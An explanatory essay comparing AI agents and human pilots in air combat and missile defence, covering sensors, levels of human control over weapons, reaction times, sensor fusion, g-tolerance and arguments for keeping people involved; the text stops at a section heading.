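# Whether AI would outperform human pilots in air combat and missile defence, and what people could still contribute

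## How air combat and missile defence work, and who makes the decisions

Air combat is fighting between aircraft in flight. Missile defence is destroying incoming missiles before they reach their targets. Armed forces automated parts of both long ago, and they are now testing software that does more of the pilot's work. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16, a standard American fighter, in tests at an air base in Florida. An AI agent here is software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres or tactics from moment to moment, usually after training in simulation. A human pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor the agent and could take back control with a switch.

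Whether such software would beat a good pilot is a separate question from whether software should decide when to launch an interceptor, the missile that destroys another missile. People often argue about the two together, as a single matter of machines and reaction times, but different people do the two jobs. Pilots fly fighters, while crews on the ground or aboard ships do most of the work of missile defence. Soldiers in a control station operate Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, and sailors operate Aegis, its counterpart at sea. Some lawmakers already treat the two questions differently. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July that would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile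 defence.

Air combat and missile defence partly overlap. Fighters also shoot down drones and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small aircraft. In April 2024, American and British pilots destroyed Iranian drones on their way to Israel. Patriot crews can fire at aircraft as well as missiles, and must tell one from the other.

### What the sensors measure

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, which gives an object's distance and direction. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding. Radar works at night and through cloud, but an enemy can detect the transmission. Infrared sensors measure heat, such as that from an engine's exhaust. They give a precise direction and emit nothing, but a single infrared sensor cannot measure distance directly. Optical sensors are cameras that record visible light. They show shape and markings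 in daylight and clear air. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the reflections, which gives very exact distances and a three-dimensional outline, but it usually has a shorter range than radar and works poorly through cloud.

Computers combine such measurements into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Identity is often the least certain part. Military aircraft carry a radio device for identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers a coded challenge with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply may mean that it is an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed.

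### An engagement, step by step

Air combat and missile defence follow roughly the same steps. People or machines detect an object, track it, identify it, decide whether to attack it, fire, guide the weapon, and assess whether the attack worked. Different kinds of engagement allow different amounts of time for each step, and differ in whether a person or a machine does it.

A dogfight, or within-visual-range combat, is a close fight in which each aircraft manoeuvres into position to fire on the other. The pilot may first detect the opponent on radar, but once the fight starts the pilot tracks it mainly by eye. Losing sight of the other aircraft is a common way to be killed. The U.S. Navy training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering* says that even the most inept pilot will eventually beat an opponent who has lost sight of the fight. Pilots can usually identify the other aircraft easily at this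 distance, and the decision to attack is seldom in doubt because the other pilot is also trying to attack.

A pilot in a dogfight spends most of the time making small decisions about turning, climbing and trading height for speed, to point a gun or a short-range missile at the opponent first. The gun's shells are unguided, while a short-range missile typically steers toward the target's heat. After firing, the pilot looks to see whether the target is still flying and, if it is, keeps manoeuvring. An AI agent in a dogfight mostly takes over this manoeuvring, which is only part of the full sequence of steps in an engagement.

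In beyond-visual-range combat, pilots who cannot see each other fight using radar, other sensors and long-range missiles. SlashGear's *What Is BVR And Why Is It Important For Jet Fighters?* puts the missiles' range at 25 to more than 100 miles. Controllers on the ground can be the first to detect an aircraft. In the U.S. Navy training manual *Flight Procedures*, they use radar to direct fighters toward a contact long before anyone could see it. The fighters' own radars then track it. When there are several aircraft on each side, the pilots also have to work out which contact is which and agree on who shoots at whom. The flight-simulation site SimHQ lists these as separate phases, "sorting" and "targeting", between detection and the intercept.

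Identification is much harder at this range. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes how a computer, working mainly from radar, presents possible targets to the pilot. The pilot has no picture of them and decides whether to fire based on altitude, airspeed, any IFF reply and a general sense of the situation.

Quwa's *Beyond Visual Range Air to Air Missiles* (2016) explains that a missile such as the American AIM-120 steers in two stages after launch. It first flies by inertial navigation, using motion sensors to track how far and in what direction it has travelled from its starting point. Near the target, it switches on its own small radar, the seeker. Some missiles also receive corrections on the way. A missile that locks on only after launch may carry no data about a particular aircraft; it flies to a point in space, turns on the seeker and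 homes on whatever matches its settings. The pilot's control over what it hits then depends on geometry and timing. Scharre and Horowitz note that pilots use tactics and procedures to ensure that only the intended targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Afterwards, the pilot has to judge from sensor data whether the target is gone, quite possibly while evading an incoming missile.

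Two fighters 80 kilometres apart, each flying toward the other at 300 metres per second, would meet in about 133 seconds. Unless one of them turns away, everything from identifying the other aircraft to the missile's arrival has to happen in that time.

Dogfights have become rare as long-range missiles have improved, and the Navy's combat manual treats a long-range engagement as the most likely kind in a real war. According to the manual, such an engagement may still end at close quarters if the enemy survives the first missiles, the pilot notices a threat late, or the pilot has to identify the other aircraft by eye before shooting. Dogfighting skill therefore still matters, but a contest that starts with two aircraft in sight of each other leaves out most of what a fighter pilot would probably have to do.

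In the Patriot missile defence system, a ground radar detects and identifies objects and sends the data to a computer in the control station. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the computer then calculates a point where the interceptor and target should meet, and the interceptor flies toward it. The station can radio new sensor readings to the interceptor to change its course, and in the last stretch the interceptor's own radar tracks the target. The crew then uses the ground radar again to assess whether the threat is gone and, if there is time, whether to fire again.

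During an engagement, a Patriot crew's work consists almost entirely of identifying targets and deciding whether to fire, with no manoeuvring for position. US Army rules leave the decision to fire on aircraft and cruise missiles to a person, but crews usually let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which a rocket throws high into the air and which then fall at great speed. The flying skill of fighter pilots is therefore no reason to keep people in a Patriot control station. Any case for keeping them there has to rest on what they add to the identification or the decision in the seconds or minutes they have.

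### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on these weapons distinguish three degrees of human control. The definitions in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, are nearly the same as those in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026).

A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each engagement before the weapon fires, as a pilot does when launching an AIM-120 at a chosen aircraft.

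With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, can operate this way. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage.

With a human *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Israel's Harpy drone searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it. Whoever launches it knows the kind of target it will strike but not which one. Harpy dates from the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out, so this degree of autonomy is not new.

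In practice, the three differ mainly in how much time passes between the start of a machine's failure and the moment when a person can correct it, a delay Scharre (2016) examines in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A machine with a human in the loop stops after each task and waits, so the person can catch an error before the next shot. A person on the loop needs time to notice a problem and work out what to do. With a person out of the loop, correction has to wait until the task is over. The longer the delay and the more dangerous the task, the more damage a failing system can do. In missile defence, the delay can be longer than the engagement. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a supervising crew may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and may only be able to prevent the next one. Human Rights Watch goes further and counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited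 to matter.

The labels apply more to how a weapon is used than to the weapon itself. A Phalanx crew can change its degree of control in the middle of an attack. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But in an interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described operators making the final decision on each target, which puts them in the loop.

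A label also means little unless it refers to a specific task. In the Florida tests, the pilot was on the loop for flying the F-16, but that does not determine who would fire its missiles. The US Air Force is also planning collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Horowitz describes them as largely autonomous in flight, with a human pilot overseeing the use of force. Who should fly an aircraft can therefore be a separate question from who should fire its weapons. Even the AIM-120 does not fit a single label. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, notes that a human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the missile's flight to the target.

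Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US rules in 2023, would give up the "loop" terms for this sort of reason. The rules require "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, but they do not use the phrase "human in the loop". They also do not forbid lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms. His objection is fair where people apply the terms loosely to a whole aircraft or a whole war, but the terms are still useful when they refer to the single decision to fire at a particular target.

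### Three things "outperform" can mean

The narrowest meaning of "outperform" is winning more duels, in which one aircraft shoots down another or an interceptor hits an incoming missile. Duels are well suited to testing because they give a clear score and engineers can run thousands of them in simulation.

Commanders care more about achieving the mission without losing too many aircraft and crews, or using too much money and ammunition, than about winning individual fights. Fighters escorting bombers succeed if the bombers get through, even if the fighters shoot nothing down. Suppose a base has 20 interceptors and fires two at every incoming object. If the enemy sends ten cheap drones and then one ballistic missile, the defence destroys all ten drones but has no interceptors left to stop the missile from destroying the base.

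The remaining meaning is avoiding unlawful or mistaken killing. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons could not meet these rules of distinction and proportionality. Friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, often breaks no law. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed the two people aboard. The shot would count as a success if judged purely as a duel, but Brookings recounts that the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

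These aims can conflict in a single decision. A pilot who flies close enough to identify an aircraft by eye is less likely to kill the wrong people, but gives up the advantage of a long-range missile. An AI agent rewarded only for kills during training would probably learn to fire early.

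## The case for the machine: speed, combined sensors and consistency

Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot, ran DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated F-16 dogfights that ended in 2020 with an AI agent facing a human pilot. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he compared the change he expected to the arrival of tanks in the First World War, and asked how today's fighter pilots were "not the horse-mounted cavalry of the 21st century".

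Javorsek's own programme would have kept pilots in the cockpit, although the remark sounds like a call to retire them. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, its goal was to turn pilots from operators of an aircraft into "mission battle commanders", who would leave the manoeuvring of nearby uncrewed aircraft to software. Under that plan, steering and shooting by hand would become obsolete, as the cavalry did.

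Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force until January 2025, told a defence conference in December 2023 that time was the critical parameter on the battlefield, and said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, from the U.S. Air Force, reports that he accepted that people could supervise the AI, but expected them to lose if they tried to intervene. He has since applied the same reasoning to the choice of targets. In July he said to "let the AI do it" once AI decides better than a person whom to kill and the service is confident of that. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that he wanted testing to establish that confidence.

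Kendall's argument is mostly about time. Advocates also point to combined sensors, harder turns, freedom from fatigue and fear, equal skill in every copy, and the fact that no pilot dies if the aircraft is shot down. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Reaction time

A simple reaction is one response to one signal. *Effect of Video Observation and Motor Imagery on Simple Reaction Time*, a study of cadet pilots, defines a choice reaction as one involving several signals that call for different responses. Choice reactions take much longer than simple ones. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after they subtracted the delays in the monitor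 and mouse. For a companion experiment, reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), they asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue letter P and another for letters of a different colour or shape. The average was 550 milliseconds, and even the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, averaged 472 milliseconds.

Fighter pilots are not average adults, and practice helps with familiar choices, but it does not seem to remove the basic delay. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that expert drone-racing pilots react in 220 milliseconds on average, close to an ordinary adult's simple reaction time. Their autonomous racing drone, Swift, took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command.

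An AI pilot's reaction time includes the time a sensor needs to detect a change and a computer needs to interpret it, but advocates often quote only the speed of the control loop. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that came second in the trials, which could change its commands 50 times per simulated second, or every 20 milliseconds. That figure excludes both delays, and the simulation gave the agent its opponent's position, speed and attitude with no sensor noise. Outside a simulation, data often arrive more slowly than the loop runs. Swift's camera delivered 30 pictures a second. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that an interceptor drone's software was trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, but early test flights supplied only 10 to 20, leaving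 gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

As a simple illustration, a fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers these distances:

| Delay | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| One control step, AlphaDogfight agent | 20 ms | 6 m |
| Swift, from sensing to command | 40 ms | 12 m |
| Simple reaction, adults (corrected) | 213 ms | 64 m |
| Choice reaction, ages 18–24 | 472 ms | 142 m |
| Choice reaction, all adults | 550 ms | 165 m |

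A young adult making a simple choice therefore falls 130 metres behind a machine as quick as Swift. That figure is somewhat misleading because most of the distance is predictable if the aircraft is flying straight. How far the aircraft can depart from its expected path before the other side responds matters more. Suppose an opponent 500 metres ahead goes straight into a 9 g turn, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity. After 40 milliseconds it is 7 centimetres off its old path, and after 472 milliseconds it is about 10 metres off. In AlphaDogfight the gun's effective zone was a cone two degrees wide, or about 17 metres across at that distance, so a 10-metre shift would take the target from the centre of the cone to outside it.

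So the machine's quicker reaction can decide whether a shot hits in a gun fight. A good pilot recovers part of the difference by anticipating turns, because a real aircraft has to roll visibly before it can turn. Reaction time matters much less at long range. In the earlier example of two fighters closing from 80 kilometres, half a second is under half a percent of the 133 seconds before they meet. Any large time advantage for software there would have to come from working out the situation sooner, which button-pressing experiments do not measure.

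### Combining the sensors

A pilot can look at only one thing at a time, while a computer can process radar, infrared, lidar and camera data together and combine them into one estimate, which engineers call sensor fusion. The usual method is the Kalman filter, which stores each estimate with its likely error and revises both when a measurement arrives. Swift uses one to merge the drone's sightings of the racing gates with its estimate of its own motion.

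The filter begins with a prediction. It moves the track forward from the last known position at the last known speed, and it increases the likely error, because the aircraft may have turned or accelerated in the meantime. When a measurement comes in, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it. With *P* for the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* for the variance of the measurement, the update is:

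*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new position = predicted position + *K* × (measured position − predicted position)

new variance = (1 − *K*) × *P*

Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 10,000 metres away, with a typical error of 30 metres, and the radar measures 10,050 metres, with a typical error of 40 metres. Then *K* is 900 / (900 + 1,600), or 0.36. The new estimate is 10,018 metres, and its typical error is 24 metres, which is smaller than the error of either the prediction or the measurement. A working filter does this for position and speed in three dimensions at once, using matrices instead of single numbers.

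Between the prediction and the update, the computer decides which track the measurement belongs to. It compares each measurement with each predicted position and accepts a match only if the distance between them is within a limit, called a gate, which it sets from the likely errors. In the example, the two errors combine to 50 metres, so a gate of three times that would extend 150 metres on each side of the predicted position. A measurement that fits no track may start a new one, and the computer drops a track that goes too long without a match.

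If two aircraft fly 100 metres apart, either measurement fits either track. A wrong match can then attach one aircraft's identity to the other, so that later calculations, though correct, describe the wrong object. Engineers have not solved this problem. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a call for new missile-tracking software from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The unit wrote that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". It also asked for a delay of at most five seconds, and preferably two, between receiving data and displaying the result. Two seconds is several times longer than a human choice reaction. Combining data from many distant sources can take more time than a fast control loop saves.

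When two sensors measure the same quantity, the filter's update amounts to inverse-variance weighting: each measurement counts in proportion to one divided by its variance. For sensors with typical errors *a* and *b*, and no errors in common, the combined error is:

1 / √(1/*a*² + 1/*b*²)

In another example with invented figures, an aircraft is 50 kilometres away. The radar's cross-range error (its error across the line of sight) is 100 metres, and the infrared sensor's is 10 metres. The formula gives a combined error of about 9.95 metres. The infrared measurement receives 99% of the weight, and adding the radar reduces the cross-range error by 5 centimetres.

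Fusion is more useful than that number alone suggests. Infrared alone can't measure distance, so it only places the aircraft within about 10 metres either side of a line. The radar might measure the distance to within 20 metres. Together they confine the aircraft to a small region that neither could find alone. The gain comes from each sensor supplying information the other lacks, with very little coming from averaging.

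The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, and some are not. If the fighter's navigation system has a heading error of 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees), both sensors will place a target that is 50 kilometres away 50 metres too far to one side. The true error is then about 51 metres, while the computer still reports 9.95 metres. Taking more measurements with the same heading error would not remove the 50-metre offset.

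The weights can be wrong as well. Suppose the infrared sensor locks on to a decoy 150 metres to the side of the aircraft. The expected disagreement between the two sensors is about 100 metres, so the decoy passes a gate three times that size. The track then moves 149 metres towards the decoy, because the radar, which was roughly right, has only 1% of the weight. Good fusion software checks for such faults, for instance by testing whether two sensors keep disagreeing in the same direction, but it can find only faults its designers gave it a way to detect.

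Lidar and cameras are of limited use at these distances. Cloud droplets scatter the light both depend on, and even thin haze scatters a lot of it over a long path. If haze removes half the light every 5 kilometres, a camera receives about a thousandth of the light from an aircraft 50 kilometres away. A lidar pulse travels both ways, so only about a millionth of its light would be left, and the spreading of the beam reduces that further. The beam is also narrow, which makes lidar poor at searching the sky, so it usually needs another sensor to point it. A camera that spreads 1,000 pixels over a 10-degree view would show a fighter 10 metres wide as roughly one pixel at that range. Zooming in to one degree gives about 11 pixels, but the camera then covers very little of the sky. Thick cloud also blocks infrared, so a machine with all four sensors may have only radar to work with.

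Sensor fusion is plainly useful, but pilots already have it, which weakens the case for AI. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the defining features of current, fifth-generation crewed fighters, including the F-35. The computer in such an aircraft merges the measurements and shows the pilot the result. A pilot who has to read separate instruments is flying an older jet, so comparing that pilot with an AI that has fused sensors doesn't reflect current fighters.

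A narrower argument still holds, which is that an agent can take in every track, with its error figures, at each control step, whereas a pilot reads the fused picture as symbols on a display. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) reports 27 intercepts in which an agent flew a test jet on live infrared data. The company, which has an interest in promoting the agent, lists faster action as a benefit but also says that handing over complex tasks frees the pilot to concentrate on tactics. Chan and colleagues caution that although fusion and automation reduce manual work, they give the pilot the new job of supervising the automation and judging when to trust it.

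### Tolerance of acceleration

In a 9 g turn, a pilot's body weighs nine times as much as usual and blood drains towards the legs. Chan and colleagues report that, without protection, many people cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 to 5 g. *Combined effect of heart rate responses and the anti-G straining manoeuvre effectiveness*, a human centrifuge study, gives an average tolerance of 4.5 to 6 g for relaxed subjects when the force builds up gradually.

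Equipment and technique raise the g-force pilots can tolerate. Behm, Lawson and Martin (2026), in *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers*, estimate that an inflatable anti-g suit adds about 3 g. Pilots can add up to 4 g by tensing their legs and trunk and forcing their breath against a closed throat, if they do it properly. The practical maximum in service is about 9 g, which Behm and colleagues describe as "limited by the pilot and not the airplane". However, seats that recline by more than 55 degrees, combined with suits and straining, have let people tolerate up to 12 g.

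A pilot who passes out from g-forces is unconscious for about 12 seconds on average, then confused or disoriented for about another 16. At 300 metres per second, the aircraft flies more than 8 kilometres in that time with nobody properly in control. In one survey of British Royal Air Force aircrew that Behm and colleagues cite, 14.8% had lost consciousness from g-forces at least once. The figure had been 20.1% twelve years earlier, and the later survey attributed the fall to centrifuge training.

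High g-forces don't make software black out as they can a pilot, but removing the pilot does not strengthen the aircraft. Engineers designed the F-16 for 9 g, roughly what its pilots could stand, and an AI agent flying one has the same structural limit. The wings of a 10-tonne aircraft have to produce 90 tonnes of lift in a 9 g turn and 120 tonnes in a 12 g turn, and the load on the mountings for the engine, fuel and weapons rises by the same proportion. Behm and colleagues write that new jets can tolerate much higher forces than people can, though the exact figures are secret. To make full use of that difference, an air force would probably need an aircraft designed without a cockpit from the start.

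Such an aircraft would turn more tightly. At 300 metres per second, a 9 g turn has a radius of a little over 1,000 metres, and a 12 g turn about 770. It would also lose speed faster, because harder turning produces more drag, and a slow aircraft is vulnerable in a dogfight. The extra g is an advantage for an uncrewed design when a tight turn decides the fight. It gives no advantage when an agent flies an ordinary F-16 with a safety pilot on board, as in the Florida tests.

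### Fatigue and fear

Chan and colleagues describe evidence that fatigue on long sorties weakens vigilance and sustained attention even when a pilot's capacity for planning and complex tasks seems intact. A tired pilot may therefore fight well but be late to notice that a fight has begun. An AI agent processes the seventh hour of radar data the same way it processed the first. This is one of the stronger arguments for the machine, and it applies most to long patrols in which almost nothing happens.

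Automation that compensates for human weakness has already saved fighter pilots' lives. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when g-forces knock them out, when they lose their sense of which way is up, or when they fixate on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when a crash is imminent and pulls the aircraft up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The system is good evidence that software should sometimes override a pilot, but weaker evidence for removing the pilot, since the pilot stays aboard and the software intervenes only in the last moments before impact.

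The agent that won AlphaDogfight flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity attributes this to the agent having no instinct for self-preservation, and notes that American training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart. The rules prevent accidents, but they also matter in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and ruin the engine. The agent's boldness was therefore partly an advantage and partly a result of training that did not penalise this risk. A pilot's fear sometimes reflects real danger, so engineers training an agent without fear have to account for that danger in the reward.

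Experience also reduces fear in people. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 20 experienced F-35 pilots in which 35% showed no measurable rise in the stress hormone cortisol from flying, and pilots with more flight hours had lower cortisol levels before take-off. The group was small, and the pilots were on a training exercise rather than in combat. Still, the machine's steadiness is probably a bigger advantage over new pilots than over veterans.

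### The same skill in every copy

People vary from one another and from one moment to the next. Woods and colleagues found that the same person's reaction times typically varied from trial to trial by 40 milliseconds for simple reactions and 162 milliseconds for choice reactions, so even a person with a fast average is sometimes slow. Air forces face a larger version of this problem, because each new pilot has to learn from the beginning and some never become as good as the best.

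An air force can copy software in minutes. The F-16s in DARPA's Florida tests are converted fleet aircraft, and if the conversion works for a handful of them, the best available agent could in principle fly every converted jet. A lesson from one flight could also reach the whole fleet with the next software update, whereas pilots have to share lessons in briefings and practise them separately. The X-62A VISTA, an earlier modified F-16, sends data from real flights back into a simulator for further training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024).

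Kaufmann and colleagues provide the best physical test of consistency, although a racing drone is very different from a fighter. Their AI-piloted drone, Swift, won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions, and its lap times were faster on average and less variable than theirs. Some of the human variation was deliberate, because champions with a clear lead slowed down to avoid crashing. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, so it took too much risk when ahead and possibly too little when behind. Eight of its ten defeats came from collisions with a gate or the other drone, and two from being slower.

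Swift also depended on the track looking as it had during training. The champions coped with changes in lighting that could make its vision system fail, and they could sometimes crash at full speed and carry on. Training in more varied conditions would reduce this weakness, as the developers suggest, but in war the enemy will try to create conditions that the training left out.

Identical copies can all fail at once. Suppose each of 100 pilots has an independent 5% chance of falling for a new kind of decoy. About five will be fooled, and the others can warn them. If 100 copies of one agent meet the same decoy under the same conditions, they will probably all be right or all be wrong. Running several different agents in one fleet would lower the risk but sacrifice some of the consistency that made copying attractive. Consistency is most useful in stable tasks that engineers have tested thoroughly,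 such as keeping a gun aimed at a manoeuvring target.

### Willingness to lose the aircraft

A commander can send an uncrewed aircraft somewhere it will probably not survive. Air forces call such aircraft "attritable", which Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* defines as cheap enough that losing one in combat would not be devastating. Kendall told reporters in 2024 that smaller, cheaper jets under AI control were the way ahead. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could draw the enemy's fire and use up its ammunition while the crewed fighters stayed safer.

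Unlike the others, this argument holds even if the AI is not the better pilot. Suppose a crewed fighter costs $80 million and an uncrewed one $20 million. A side that loses three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed fighter it shoots down has lost $60 million worth of aircraft to destroy $80 million worth, and none of its pilots have died. The exchange is less favourable if the cheap aircraft carry such poor radars and so few missiles that they rarely shoot anything down, or if factories cannot replace them quickly enough.

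Taking the pilot out of the aircraft saves lives whether software or a pilot on the ground flies it. But remote control adds a delay to every command, and an enemy can jam the radio link. An uncrewed fighter that has to keep fighting after losing the link needs onboard software that can fly and make tactical decisions on its own.

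## The case for the human, and the case for dividing the work

Stew Campbell, a retired wing commander who led a Royal Air Force (RAF) squadron, has helped test Centaur, an AI pilot from the European company Helsing. In Forces News' *Digital dogfight*, he hopes that within five or ten years human pilots will be unable to "compete on the same playing field", though he still expects air forces to keep some pilots. Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, who heads the RAF and flew on the front line for 15 years, conceded to a London audience in October 2026 that AI, with the right management, "can be better than a human", according to Forces News' *Are RAF's Top Guns heading for extinction?*.

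A case for keeping people doesn't have to rest on flying skill. In one version, a person stays in command of the fight, choosing tactics and targets as it happens. In the other, machines do the tasks that need speed, and people choose the aims and limits, possibly before take-off.

Supporters of human command use four arguments and often fail to distinguish them. *The shifting role of human pilots in the future of air warfare*, an essay in a Georgetown University journal, credits pilots in one sentence with thinking like their adversaries, drawing on experience and adjusting to the psychology of combat. These are different abilities, and evidence against one may not weaken the case for the others.

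### People act unpredictably

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An AI agent predicts its opponent from the behaviour it met in training.
2. A human pilot can act in ways unlike anything in that training.
3. To win, the agent must predict its opponent correctly. *(This premise carries the weight.)*
4. Therefore, a human pilot can defeat the agent by acting unpredictably.

Someone can accept that pilots are unpredictable and that the agent will sometimes mispredict them, and still reject the conclusion. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the right reply to every move never loses, however oddly the opponent plays. Similarly, an agent with fast enough reactions might be able to answer a surprising turn once it sees it.

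How much an agent has to predict depends partly on the weapon. In the earlier example of a fighter 500 metres ahead turning at 9 g, a shell that averages 1,000 metres per second would take half a second to arrive. The agent has to allow for the 11 metres or so that the target can shift in that time, but it doesn't need to know what the target's pilot is planning. A long-range missile may fly for a minute or more, which gives the pilot time to turn back, dive or release decoys. The unpredictability argument is therefore stronger the more that winning depends on guessing the pilot's plan rather than the next half-second of motion.

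In Mind Matters' *#6 AI Smash Hit 2020!* (2021), the engineers Robert J. Marks and Eric Holloway discussed the AlphaDogfight final. Holloway said the pilot was "toast" once the agent had brought the fight into the small region where it had learned to get a kill, but that a pilot who widened the fight, with more options and a longer-term plan, might still win. Marks added that pilots could probably learn the limits of an agent's movements and exploit them.

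According to Marks, the human wins by predicting the AI, whether or not the AI can predict the human. This depends on the AI's exploitability, which is the game theory term for how much an opponent who knows a strategy's weaknesses can gain against it. The weakness has to last, and some pilots have to survive long enough to find it and tell the others. The same trick should then work against every copy of the AI.

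### People cope with situations nobody trained for

One argument for human pilots is that they can handle surprises in war, such as a new enemy weapon or a sensor failure that no engineer foresaw. The Georgetown essay attributes this ability to thousands of flight hours, debriefs, deployments and joint exercises, and argues that this experience "cannot be learned or ingrained into an algorithm".

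The argument that humans have an advantage in experience is hard to defend if experience means the amount of practice. Smyth described an industry demonstration in which AI models fought each other in simulation around the clock for 14 days, supposedly gaining the equivalent of 50 years of human training. He had needed 15 years to understand the tactics involved. Helsing claims that an AI pilot can learn as much in a week as a person could in more than 100 years.

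Both figures come from industry and measure how long the agents practised, not how varied the practice was. If a simulator gets a missile's behaviour wrong, another 50 years of practice in it will only reinforce the agent's mistake. Javorsek, who ran AlphaDogfight, worried about this in his own contest. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said, according to The Next Web, and he suspected that the winning agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact".

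The better form of the argument concerns situations that training did not cover. A pilot who has never seen a particular fault can reason about it from general knowledge of engines, weather or people. The champion drone racers did something similar, on a small scale, when the lighting changed.

Surprises in combat are also hard on people. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists fabricated outputs and misclassifications among the weaknesses of military AI, but adds that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make human decisions less reliable too, especially when time is short. The argument for the human holds only if people would cope better than the agent with the same surprise.

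### People read intent and context

Suppose an aircraft crosses a border at 250 metres per second and does not answer an IFF challenge. On the first day of a war, it is probably attacking. An hour after a ceasefire, its crew may have a failed radio, and at any time its pilot may be defecting. The radar readings could be identical in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowledge of politics, of orders and of what happened that morning.

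A press article reposted on a flight-simulation forum, in the thread *Falcon 4 in the real world*, argues that an AI pilot might be unable to judge whether an attack was permitted, because strategic and political knowledge would be hard to give to an AI. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who researches automation, dismissed the AlphaDogfight result for a related reason. In a post that The Next Web reproduced, she called dogfighting "extremely rules based" and asked people to call her when the AI in the plane could consistently tell combatants from non-combatants.

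Cummings wrote that in 2020. Language models can now process orders, maps and news reports, so it is harder to argue that software cannot take in political context at all. This does not show that software would use that context correctly when a track is doubtful and a missile is ready to fire.

The person who supplies context doesn't have to be in the cockpit, since a controller on the ground may know more about the ceasefire than the pilot does. In the reposted article, Nick Colosimo of the British manufacturer BAE Systems doubts that radio links will ever be dependable enough for a controller to fill this role, because of jamming and crowded frequencies. The article adds that a lost link often doesn't matter, because the aircraft can fly home. Losing the link would be an unacceptable risk for an aircraft carrying nuclear missiles, and France planned to put such missiles on its version of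 a future European fighter. The argument for a person on board is therefore strongest where the link may fail and a wrong decision would be catastrophic.

Lockheed Martin's *Future Fighters* also bases its case for the human on context, in a section headed "Context is Key". Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, so it has an obvious interest in crewed jets, although it also develops AI agents and recommends using both.

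In a discussion that Military Times covered in July, Kendall, the former head of the US Air Force, said that sending armed people anywhere carries some risk "because of human emotions". He compared this to a traffic stop, saying many Americans would rather be stopped by a robot than by a police officer because the robot's makers can program it never to shoot, or to shoot only if a specified event occurs. Fear or anger may make a person act worse than a machine, even if the person understands the situation better.

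### People can answer for what they do

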